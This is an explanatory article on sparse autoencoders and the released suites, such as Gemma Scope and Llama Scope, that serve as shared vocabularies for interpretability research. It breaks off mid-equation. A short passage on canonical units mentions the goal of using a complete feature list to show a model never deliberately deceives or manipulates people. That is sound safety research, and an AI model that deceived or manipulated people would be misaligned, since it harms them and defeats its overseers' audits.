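# Released sparse autoencoder suites as shared vocabularies for interpretability research

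## Sparse autoencoders, latents and dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a set of thousands or millions. Researchers apply SAEs mainly to language models. A language model's raw activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but many of the learned directions have a recognisable meaning. One may correspond to feminine pronouns, for example, and another to adjectives about a person's expertise. Training SAEs for a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers download them from public collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and state their findings about particular units in those files. Readers can't easily judge how much such a finding depends on the file unless they know what an SAE computes and which parts of it come from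 the developer's choices or from chance.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, usually called the MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it:

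$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the value of such a vector for one token, in the residual stream or elsewhere, such as at the MLP's output.

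The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Neurons inside the MLP seem easier to interpret, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, but they are often unreadable too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

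The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features (concepts or properties of the text) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, in addition to any abstract concepts, in a space of a few thousand dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept more than two, but they interfered with each other, so the presence of one feature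 looked like the faint presence of others. This interference usually does little harm because rare features seldom occur together.

In principle, a model has plenty of room for superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all $m$ so that a linear readout recovers each within a fixed error. For a fixed $k$, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A trained model need not use this capacity, and polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about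 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

### The equations

If activations really are sums of many overlapping directions, few of them present at a time, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. For an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the SAE as an encoder and a decoder:

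$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a code $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$ and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$. Written out, the second line is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

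where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each of the $M$ learned units is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the latent's encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and $d_i$ is its decoder vector, the direction it adds. The full set of latents in one trained SAE is its dictionary, and $M$ is the width.

Much of the early literature uses "feature" for both the learned unit and the concept. Lieberum and colleagues usefully separate the two. A latent is a set of weights in a file, which anybody with the file can inspect. A feature is something the language model itself represents, and Barez and colleagues require its activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect the model's expression of that concept. Calling a latent "the feminine-pronoun feature" is therefore a hypothesis, and it may be only partly right.

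Training minimises a loss with two terms that pull against each other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use too many dictionary elements, and the coefficient $\lambda$ weights this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

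Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and set $S$ to the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' activations. Each active latent adds to this penalty in proportion to its activation, so training pushes weak activations to zero but also shrinks strong ones. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) consider this shrinkage the method's main defect because it makes the reconstruction worse. Halving the encoder's weights and biases while doubling the decoder vectors also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Developers usually close this loophole by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one.

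TopK autoencoders enforce sparsity without a penalty. In the version from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the encoder computes all $M$ values, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the reconstruction error, and L0 equals $k$. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

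JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, and the penalty is the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore substitute an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold, and show that, over a batch of activations, this estimates the true slope of the expected loss. The number of active latents can differ from token to token. To control the average number, developers tune $\lambda$ or penalise the squared distance from a target L0, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) do in *Gemma Scope 2*.

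### A worked example

In a small example, the activation is $x = (2, 2)$ and the dictionary has three latents with decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, and all biases are zero. The encoder's raw values are the dot products of $x$ with the three vectors, which are 2, 2 and 2.8.

TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest value. The code is $(0, 0, 2.8)$, the reconstruction is $2.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24)$, and the squared error is $0.32^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.16$. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 on every latent gives the same code. ReLU alone would leave all three latents active, and the reconstruction would be too large, at $(3.68, 4.24)$. Adding an encoder bias of −2 sets the first two latents to zero, but it also reduces the third to 0.8, which shrinks the reconstruction to $(0.48, 0.64)$. Training would find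 better weights than these, so the example exaggerates the conflict between removing unwanted latents and measuring the remaining ones accurately. A separate threshold avoids that conflict.

The same activation has a second sparse description. With thresholds of 1, 1 and 3, the JumpReLU code is $(2, 2, 0)$ and the reconstruction is exact, but it uses two active latents instead of one. The JumpReLU loss is $0.16 + \lambda$ for the single latent and $2\lambda$ for the pair, so the single latent has the lower loss if $\lambda$ is above 0.16, and the pair does if it is below. The value of $\lambda$, which is set before training, therefore determines which latents describe the activation.

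### What the developer chooses, and why the numbering is arbitrary

The developer picks a layer and a site within it (commonly the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output), a width, a sparsity level, and the text that will supply the activations. These choices can vary together. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with about 16 thousand latents on 4 billion tokens and those with about a million latents on 16 billion, so comparing these widths also means comparing different amounts of training data.

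The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and, in some studies, the order of the data. In the Gemma Scope recipe, the decoder vectors start as random directions of length one, the encoder starts as a copy of them, and the biases start at zero. Training then adjusts the encoder, decoder, biases and thresholds without a predefined list of concepts to find.

Some of an SAE's latents die in training, so its working vocabulary can be smaller than its width. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents trained with countermeasures.

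In ordinary training, the order of the latents has no meaning. Swapping latents 1 and 3 in the example, along with their encoder vectors, decoder vectors and thresholds, changes the code from $(0, 0, 2.8)$ to $(2.8, 0, 0)$ but leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged, so nothing ties a concept to a position. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that two runs could learn the same dictionary and number it differently. Whether they do learn the same dictionary is a separate question. Some newer methods train the first latents in the list to reconstruct the activation on their own, so an early position is a rough sign of importance, but it doesn't indicate which concept the latent represents. "Latent 12,314" therefore identifies a latent only within its own checkpoint, the file of trained weights. A usable reference also gives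 the model, layer, site, width and L0, and the seed if the developer has released more than one.

### Ablation, steering and transcoders

To test what a latent does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes the latent's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activation and lets the model continue. In the example, ablating latent 3 subtracts $(1.68, 2.24)$ from $(2, 2)$, leaving $(0.32, -0.24)$, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder vector, or holds the latent at a fixed value, to change the model's output. Adding $5 d_3$ moves the activation to $(5, 6)$. Both interventions use the decoder vector, while the examples people look at to interpret a latent depend on its encoder.

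A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE and a different target. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so it stands in for a computation, where an SAE only redescribes a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method to trace circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a behaviour. Suppose one wants to know how strongly an earlier latent drives a later one. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the answer runs through thousands of neurons and changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct effect at the same token is a simple product:

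$$\text{contribution} = f_{\text{earlier}}(x) \times (d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}})$$

Here $d$ is the earlier latent's decoder vector and $e$ is the later latent's encoder vector. Only the first factor depends on the input, since the weights fix the second. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. McDougall and colleagues use what they call a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output and leaves the latents to account for the nonlinear part of the MLP.

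### Labels and detection scores

The latents in a dictionary come without descriptions, and there can be up to a million of them, too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens between markers and their strengths listed after the excerpt, and asked for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at 200 dollars per million latents. The description depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. With only the strongest activations, it writes a crisp description that fails on weaker ones,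 while with the whole range it tends to write one that is too broad.

A detection score measures how well a label predicts which excerpts activate the latent. A second model, the scorer, is given the label and a mixture of activating and non-activating excerpts, and predicts which ones activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. A perfect scorer with a perfect label would score 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In their examples, a latent with a label about feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95. Another, whose label covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68, as one would expect for such a broad label.

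The detection score measures how well a label predicts when a latent is active, not how the latent affects the output. For example, latent 157 of an SAE with 131 thousand latents at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. This effect is simple to describe, but the latent's detection score is only 0.6 because the contexts in which it is active follow no simple pattern.

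The scores are also noisy for single latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents while varying one part of the procedure at a time, and measured the share of the variance that came from lasting differences between latents. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. Detection was the steadiest of the four scores they tried. Its share was 0.82 and 0.93 on their two models when they reworded the labels, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew a fresh random sample of activating examples from the same text. Paulo and colleagues had found that the choice of text hardly mattered, which is compatible with this result if their finding reflects averages. Across four bodies of text, van der Ben and colleagues' mean detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with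 the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. A dictionary's average score can therefore be informative even when the scores of its individual latents are not.

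## How released suites and feature browsers became common references

Before mid-2024, researchers had few SAEs to download. Joseph Bloom, who originally developed SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, had published some for GPT-2 small and the first Gemma 2B. Gao and colleagues had released theirs for GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that SAEs for newer models mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer. Many also belonged to proprietary models that outsiders could not run. An SAE at one layer may be enough to find a concept, but following a computation through the model requires SAEs at every layer, which few groups outside industry could afford to train.

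### What the suites contain

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 to fill this gap. The suite covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Each site has dictionaries of two standard widths, 16 thousand latents and either 65 or 131 thousand, for a total of 408. A few dozen others are SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model, a set of transcoders, and SAEs of seven widths, up to about a million latents, for one layer each of the 2B and 9B models. Most dictionaries come at several levels of sparsity, so the suite has over 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues put the main release at more than 30 million latents, though they expect many of these to overlap.

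The whole project took over 20 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A single SAE takes far less. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131 thousand latents in 45 milliseconds, and at that speed 8 billion tokens take about a day. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site and layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20,000 tebibytes) in total. A university group might manage to train a few such SAEs, but could hardly train four hundred. Google DeepMind released the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution.

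Llama Scope followed in October 2024 with 256 SAEs for the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32 or 128 thousand latents. It trained them with a modified TopK method and then converted them to JumpReLU, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Each site at each layer has four SAEs, one for each combination of two widths (16 thousand and 262 thousand latents) and two sparsities. Four layers of each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of its depth, have a larger selection of SAEs, with up to a million latents for the residual stream. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the suite also has transcoders for every layer and some models that span several layers, including crosscoders,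 whose latents read one layer and help to reconstruct that layer and later ones.

The training recipe changed too. McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that are active too often, and a strong enough penalty could eliminate every latent active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also used a Matryoshka loss, one of the methods that make a low index a rough sign of a latent's importance, whereas the indices in Gemma Scope are arbitrary.

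Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for the residual stream at all layers of seven models. Multiplying out the layers and settings gives 544 SAEs. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these two, the narrower SAEs have an L0 of 50 and the wider ones an L0 of 100, so any comparison between the widths also involves a difference in sparsity. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the other suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained on chat models and followed Gemma Scope in choosing sites and using JumpReLU. When they described the suite in June 2026, they promised to release the weights in the coming months.

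| Suite | Date | Language models | Sites and layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Three sites, every layer of 2B and 9B | 16K to 1M |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer | 32K, 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat | Three sites plus transcoders, every layer | 16K to 1M |
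| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B, chat | Three sites, every layer of 1.7B and 4B | 16K, 65K (for 1.7B) |

### The address of a latent

Researchers usually identify a latent across papers by its address on Neuronpedia, a feature browser that gives each latent its own page. The address consists of the model, the source and the latent's index. For example, one of Bloom's early latents is listed under Gemma-2B, `10-res-jb`, 1301, where the source gives the layer (10), the residual stream and Bloom's initials. Its automatic label is about skin ageing and skin conditions. Gemma Scope's addresses also include the width, as in `18-gemmascope-res-16k`.

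This short form omits the L0, although several SAEs can share a layer, site and width and differ only in sparsity. A configuration line further down the page gives the path of the exact file, `google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res/layer_18/width_16k/average_l0_74`. This path and the index together identify a single set of weights. If a paper gives only "layer 18, 16k", readers have to guess which file it used, and they usually guess the default one.

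Neuronpedia's page for one latent in that dictionary gives three labels, each from a different language model: one about mentions of the word "medium" in various contexts, one about "medium" followed by certain nouns, and a third that is just "medium term". None of the labels has a score. The differences are small, but two papers could quote different labels for the same latent and both be quoting Neuronpedia correctly. The examples on the page come from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, drawn from a public text collection called the Pile. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAE on a different mixture, similar to the data for the first Gemma models, so the examples may not include the contexts that shaped the latent in training.

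Some dictionaries also have a page of quality scores. Neuronpedia's page for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the language model's prediction loss as 2.94 normally, 3.05 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 12.44 when the activation is ablated. The reconstruction avoids 9.39 of the 9.50 points of loss that ablation adds, which gives a score of 0.99. That is a good result for the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't measure the quality of individual latents, such as latent 1301.

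The L0 in a Gemma Scope file name is best treated as an identifier, because it is an average that Google DeepMind measured on its own text and can differ on other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values of 38.3 and 76.1 on Wikipedia text for two SAEs at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B whose file names give 36 and 70. Gemma Scope 2 replaces the number with a word, as on Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b-it · 13-gemmascope-2-res-65k*, where the path ends in `l0_medium`. Medium means 30 to 60 active latents. The top category starts at 60 on the model card that McDougall and colleagues provide for the 4B chat model but at 90 in Google DeepMind's announcement, so one has to open the configuration file for the exact figure.

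The same card also mistakenly describes the 4B chat model's residual-stream folder as a set of SAEs for the 270M base model, presumably because somebody copied the text from another card. The card for Google's *gemma scope 2b pt res* opens with a warning about small labelling problems and some duplicate SAEs. Width labels are also inconsistent, with 64k and 65k both meaning 65,536 latents, and 256k and 262k both meaning 262,144.

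A user with the right file can still compute the wrong activations. Lieberum and colleagues scaled the model's activations during training and then built the scaling into the released weights, so users can feed in unscaled activations. Users of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, however, must subtract the mean from each vector, normalise it and subtract the decoder bias before encoding. The developers of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope also left out start, end and padding tokens in training, so a latent's activation on the first token of a prompt falls outside what the SAE was trained to represent. Qwen-Scope's developers filtered out activations with very large norms, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that they did not specify the exact threshold, so anyone replicating the work would have to guess it.

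### How a few checkpoints became the default

Few users want to choose among 2,000 files, and with SAELens they don't have to. The library loads an SAE from two strings, a release name and an identifier within the release. One release for Gemma 2 2B is called `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, and a typical identifier in it is `layer_0/width_16k/canonical`. The identifier includes the layer and width but not the L0, so users don't need to specify it.

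Google's model card defines the canonical SAE as the one whose average L0 is closest to 100, which the team expected to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". At layer 12, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* includes SAEs with a million latents and L0s of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207. The one with an L0 of 107 is therefore canonical, and Neuronpedia uses the same file for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*. A reader who looks up a latent in the browser and then loads the canonical SAE of that width gets the same weights. The other SAEs are also public, but they lack this ready-made match between browser and code.

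The choice rests on convenience. Google did not claim that an L0 of 100 gives the truest description of the model, and the previous section's worked example shows how the sparsity setting can decide which latents describe an activation. The defaults also differ in sparsity, since the nearest available L0 may be some way from 100. The dictionary in Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope demo, for example, has an L0 of 71. The name also carries a small risk. Google once had a folder called "canonical" next to these files and later deleted it, and the card defines the exact choice by a SAELens file as it stood on 22 October 2024. The full path is safer than the name, which could load different weights if the maintainers edit that file.

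Researchers now also use "canonical" for SAEs that Google's rule doesn't cover. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests benchmarks on two canonical Gemma Scope SAEs, along with "the canonical gpt2-small 32k SAE" and the canonical Llama Scope SAE with 32 thousand latents. The word there means roughly "the one people use". The study ran each benchmark with five seeds on the same four sets of weights, so variation across seeds reflects noise in the benchmark, not differences between training runs.

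For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind replaced the single default with advice for different purposes. For steering and for finding latents related to a behaviour, the team recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262 thousand latents and medium L0, at the four selected layers. For circuits, it recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, perhaps with only 16 thousand latents because the compute needed for tracing grows quickly. Both recommendations are sensible, but they mean that a latent in a steering paper and a node in an attribution graph will usually belong to different dictionaries, even if both papers used Gemma Scope 2 on the same model.

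### Evidence of adoption

Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, does not track downloads for the Gemma Scope repository described above or for the landing page where McDougall and colleagues introduce Gemma Scope 2. Evidence of popularity therefore has to come from what researchers use and the reasons they give.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion parameters. For models between 1 and 10 billion, they find that researchers mostly report on JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and they cite Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as examples. Studies that examine SAEs in general draw on the same few sources. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers 44 SAEs from the two Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection, and six from Qwen-Scope. Individual researchers provide some of what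 these suites lack. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) takes most of its transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, but uses one person's transcoders for Qwen 3 and, with permission, another's cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) gives the clearest reason for choosing a released suite and its browser labels. The paper tests whether a latent's label still holds when the same sentence appears in another language or script, and it uses Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia's labels because they are what a practitioner "would actually reach for". This is a good reason for a study that audits common practice, but the choice also makes the practice more common. Karne analysed the SAEs at every layer of Gemma 3 27B but could test labels only at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, because Neuronpedia had no labels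 for the others. The SAEs had 16 thousand latents and low L0, whereas Google DeepMind recommends wider SAEs with medium L0. Karne did vary width and sparsity when comparing whole sets of active latents, and that result held up.

Researchers sometimes substitute SAEs from a related model when a suite lacks the ones they need. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studies all 42 layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but Gemma Scope has SAEs for only three of them, so the study applies the base model's SAEs instead. To justify this, it cites earlier work, including tests by Lieberum and colleagues, in which base-model SAEs transferred well to chat models. That may well hold on average, but a particular latent might still have a different meaning in the chat model. A latent about refusals, for example, would come from an SAE trained on the base model's activations, and the chat model learned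 to refuse only in later training.

These examples show that released suites are used for very different kinds of work, though they don't establish what share of all SAE papers relies on one. The suites are also used in teaching. Google DeepMind says that ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, will switch its course material from Gemma Scope to Gemma Scope 2. On Neuronpedia's demo page for the new suite, McDougall and colleagues focus on safety-related latents in the 27B chat model and send newcomers to the old Gemma Scope demo first. New researchers are likely to encounter SAEs as released files with a feature browser long before they train one.

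Google DeepMind, the main supplier of these suites, said when it announced Gemma Scope 2 that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hoped the suite would be useful to others. If no comparable team takes over this work, researchers may keep citing the current dictionaries for years despite their flaws.

### One seed and shared starting points

Every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose this in personal communication, as reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026). The shared seed matters most when comparing latents across the suite. Since the seed fixes the starting weights, two SAEs of the same shape should begin with identical latents, so latent 500 at layer 12 starts as the same vector as latent 500 at layer 13. The two latents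 then train on similar data, because each layer adds to the residual stream and changes it only gradually. They could easily end up close together because they started from the same vector.

Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 and reported positive results. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose think these results probably depend on the shared seed. They don't present this as a refutation of the matching study, and I wouldn't read it as one.

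Adjacent layers carry much of the same information, so some latents should match whatever the seed. To separate this effect from the effect of a shared seed, one would need to repeat the matching on SAEs initialized with different seeds, which Gemma Scope does not include.

The same problem arises within a layer. SAEs of the same width but different L0 also share a starting point, so a latent found in both the L0 19 and the L0 107 files does not come from two independent runs. Besides their sparsity settings, the runs may differ slightly in their training data. Training jobs at Google DeepMind drew from a common buffer at different speeds, and Lieberum and colleagues mention that the jobs did not necessarily see the same data, or see it in the same order.

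Gemma Scope 2 ought to allow a proper comparison. McDougall and colleagues note in their list of released models that some groups of SAEs and transcoders include extra random seeds for only one combination of width and L0. These groups are the SAEs and transcoders at the four selected layers of each Gemma model, and the released models that span several layers. The note doesn't include the combination or the number of seeds.

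Yet eleven months after the release, Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, wrote that "no public release offers a second training seed". Li therefore trained SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M in eight runs, six with different starting weights and two with the same starting weights but a different order of data. The two statements conflict, but Li could not have learned of the extra seeds from the documentation that most users see. The card for the 4B chat model describes each folder in the repository without mentioning seeds, and neither its example identifiers for SAELens nor Neuronpedia's addresses have a field for one. Anyone planning a seed comparison should first check the repository for the extra files rather than rely on the technical paper alone.

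The extra single-layer seeds would have been little help in Li's own experiments, which need SAEs at two consecutive layers. No two of the four selected layers are consecutive; in the smallest Gemma 3 model, for example, they are layers 5, 9, 12 and 15.

Researchers who want a second dictionary for the same layer can also use SAEs from other developers. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Gemma 3 1B, all loadable through SAELens. For one version of Pythia-70M, Li uses two public sets of SAEs at the same layers, one TopK and one ReLU, both with 32,768 latents. But the matryoshka SAEs differ from Gemma Scope, and the two Pythia sets differ from each other, in both training method and starting weights. Either difference could explain why a latent has no match in the second dictionary.

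Some dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are even more closely related than two SAEs with the same seed. To save computing power, McDougall and colleagues initialized the multi-layer models from trained single-layer SAEs. They went through the layers in order, took the first latents from each SAE, and skipped any that closely resembled one already taken from an earlier layer. In a crosscoder they tracked during training, the decoder vectors moved away from their starting values but remained fairly similar to them. They take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good initial approximations for the crosscoder. Because of this shared starting point, a match between a crosscoder latent and an SAE latent is weak evidence that the two methods found the same thing independently.

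The chat-model SAEs have a similar history. McDougall and colleagues took each base-model SAE and trained it further on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and responses from the Gemma 3 chat models. Latent 500 in the chat dictionary therefore began as latent 500 in the base dictionary. Because the two dictionaries start out aligned, researchers can study what chat training changes without matching their latents first. But this also means the dictionaries agree partly by construction. If a latent has the same meaning in both, it has kept that meaning through further training on a related model, which is a weaker result than finding it in two SAEs trained from separate starts.

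## What a shared vocabulary can mean, and what counts as reproducing a result

Two groups that cite latent 12,314 of the same Gemma Scope file are referring to the same weights. They can run the same prompt, compare activations, and trace any disagreement to a bug or a wrong file path. In this sense a suite is a convention. It is a much stronger claim that its latents are the units in which the language model itself stores and combines information.

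The convention works even if that claim is false. Gemma Scope's decoder vectors started as random directions. If Google DeepMind had published the untrained file, researchers could still have cited direction 12,314, computed its activation on a sentence and got the same number, though the direction would have had no particular role in the model. Trained latents are much better than random directions, since they reconstruct activations well and many have a recognisable meaning. But agreement among researchers who share a file is not evidence of either, because they would also agree if the directions were random. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary's contents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a full list of what the model uses.

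### An instruction set and a fitted dictionary

A processor's instruction set is a different kind of shared vocabulary. RISC-V International's *Ratified Specification* page describes an instruction set that the organisation's members develop, ratify and publish free of charge. The specification assigns a bit pattern to each class of instruction. In the opcode map that Five EmbedDev reproduces from the manual, a load from memory ends in the seven bits 0000011 and a store ends in 0100011. A chip that stores data when given a load instruction is wrong, because the specification had already defined what that instruction does.

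Training a dictionary fits its latents to a sample of activations from an existing model. No document determines what latent 12,314 means, so if its label doesn't match its behaviour, the label is wrong. The RISC-V manual separates the designers' commentary from the binding text, and RISC-V International tells readers they can skip the commentary. All the labels in a feature browser are commentary in this sense, because only the weights are fixed.

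A RISC-V load also means the same thing in every program. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) doubts that this is true of latents. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the examples that activated many of them most strongly suggested something narrower. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it and may vary with context.

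The two vocabularies also differ in whether independently built copies match. Chips from two manufacturers that follow the RISC-V specification run the same basic programs, but two teams that follow the Gemma Scope recipe with different seeds may not get the same latents. A released suite is stable because everyone downloads the same files instead of training their own.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. In that analogy, the architecture's fixed operations, such as matrix multiplication, are the instruction set. A dictionary is more like the notes of an engineer who names regions of the compiled program's memory without having its source code. Another engineer might divide the memory differently and understand the program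 just as well.

### The argument for canonical units

Elhage and colleagues wanted a true list of a model's features, rather than just useful notes, because they hoped to show that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing examples cannot establish this, but someone with a complete list could go through it and perhaps show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes the same ambition but calls it vague and highly speculative. Olah notes how far it is from ordinary machine learning, which deals with average performance over a distribution of inputs.

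In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the properties such a list would need. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The safety argument depends most directly on completeness, because a missing feature could be the dangerous one. Uniqueness matters because an auditor who learns of an equally good but different list has reason to doubt both. Atomicity matters because a unit with several parts can have a label that covers only the harmless ones.

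**Uniqueness.** Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, give this premise a precise form. If $A$ and $A'$ are the decoder matrices of two training runs, the dictionaries are equivalent when

$$A' = A P D$$

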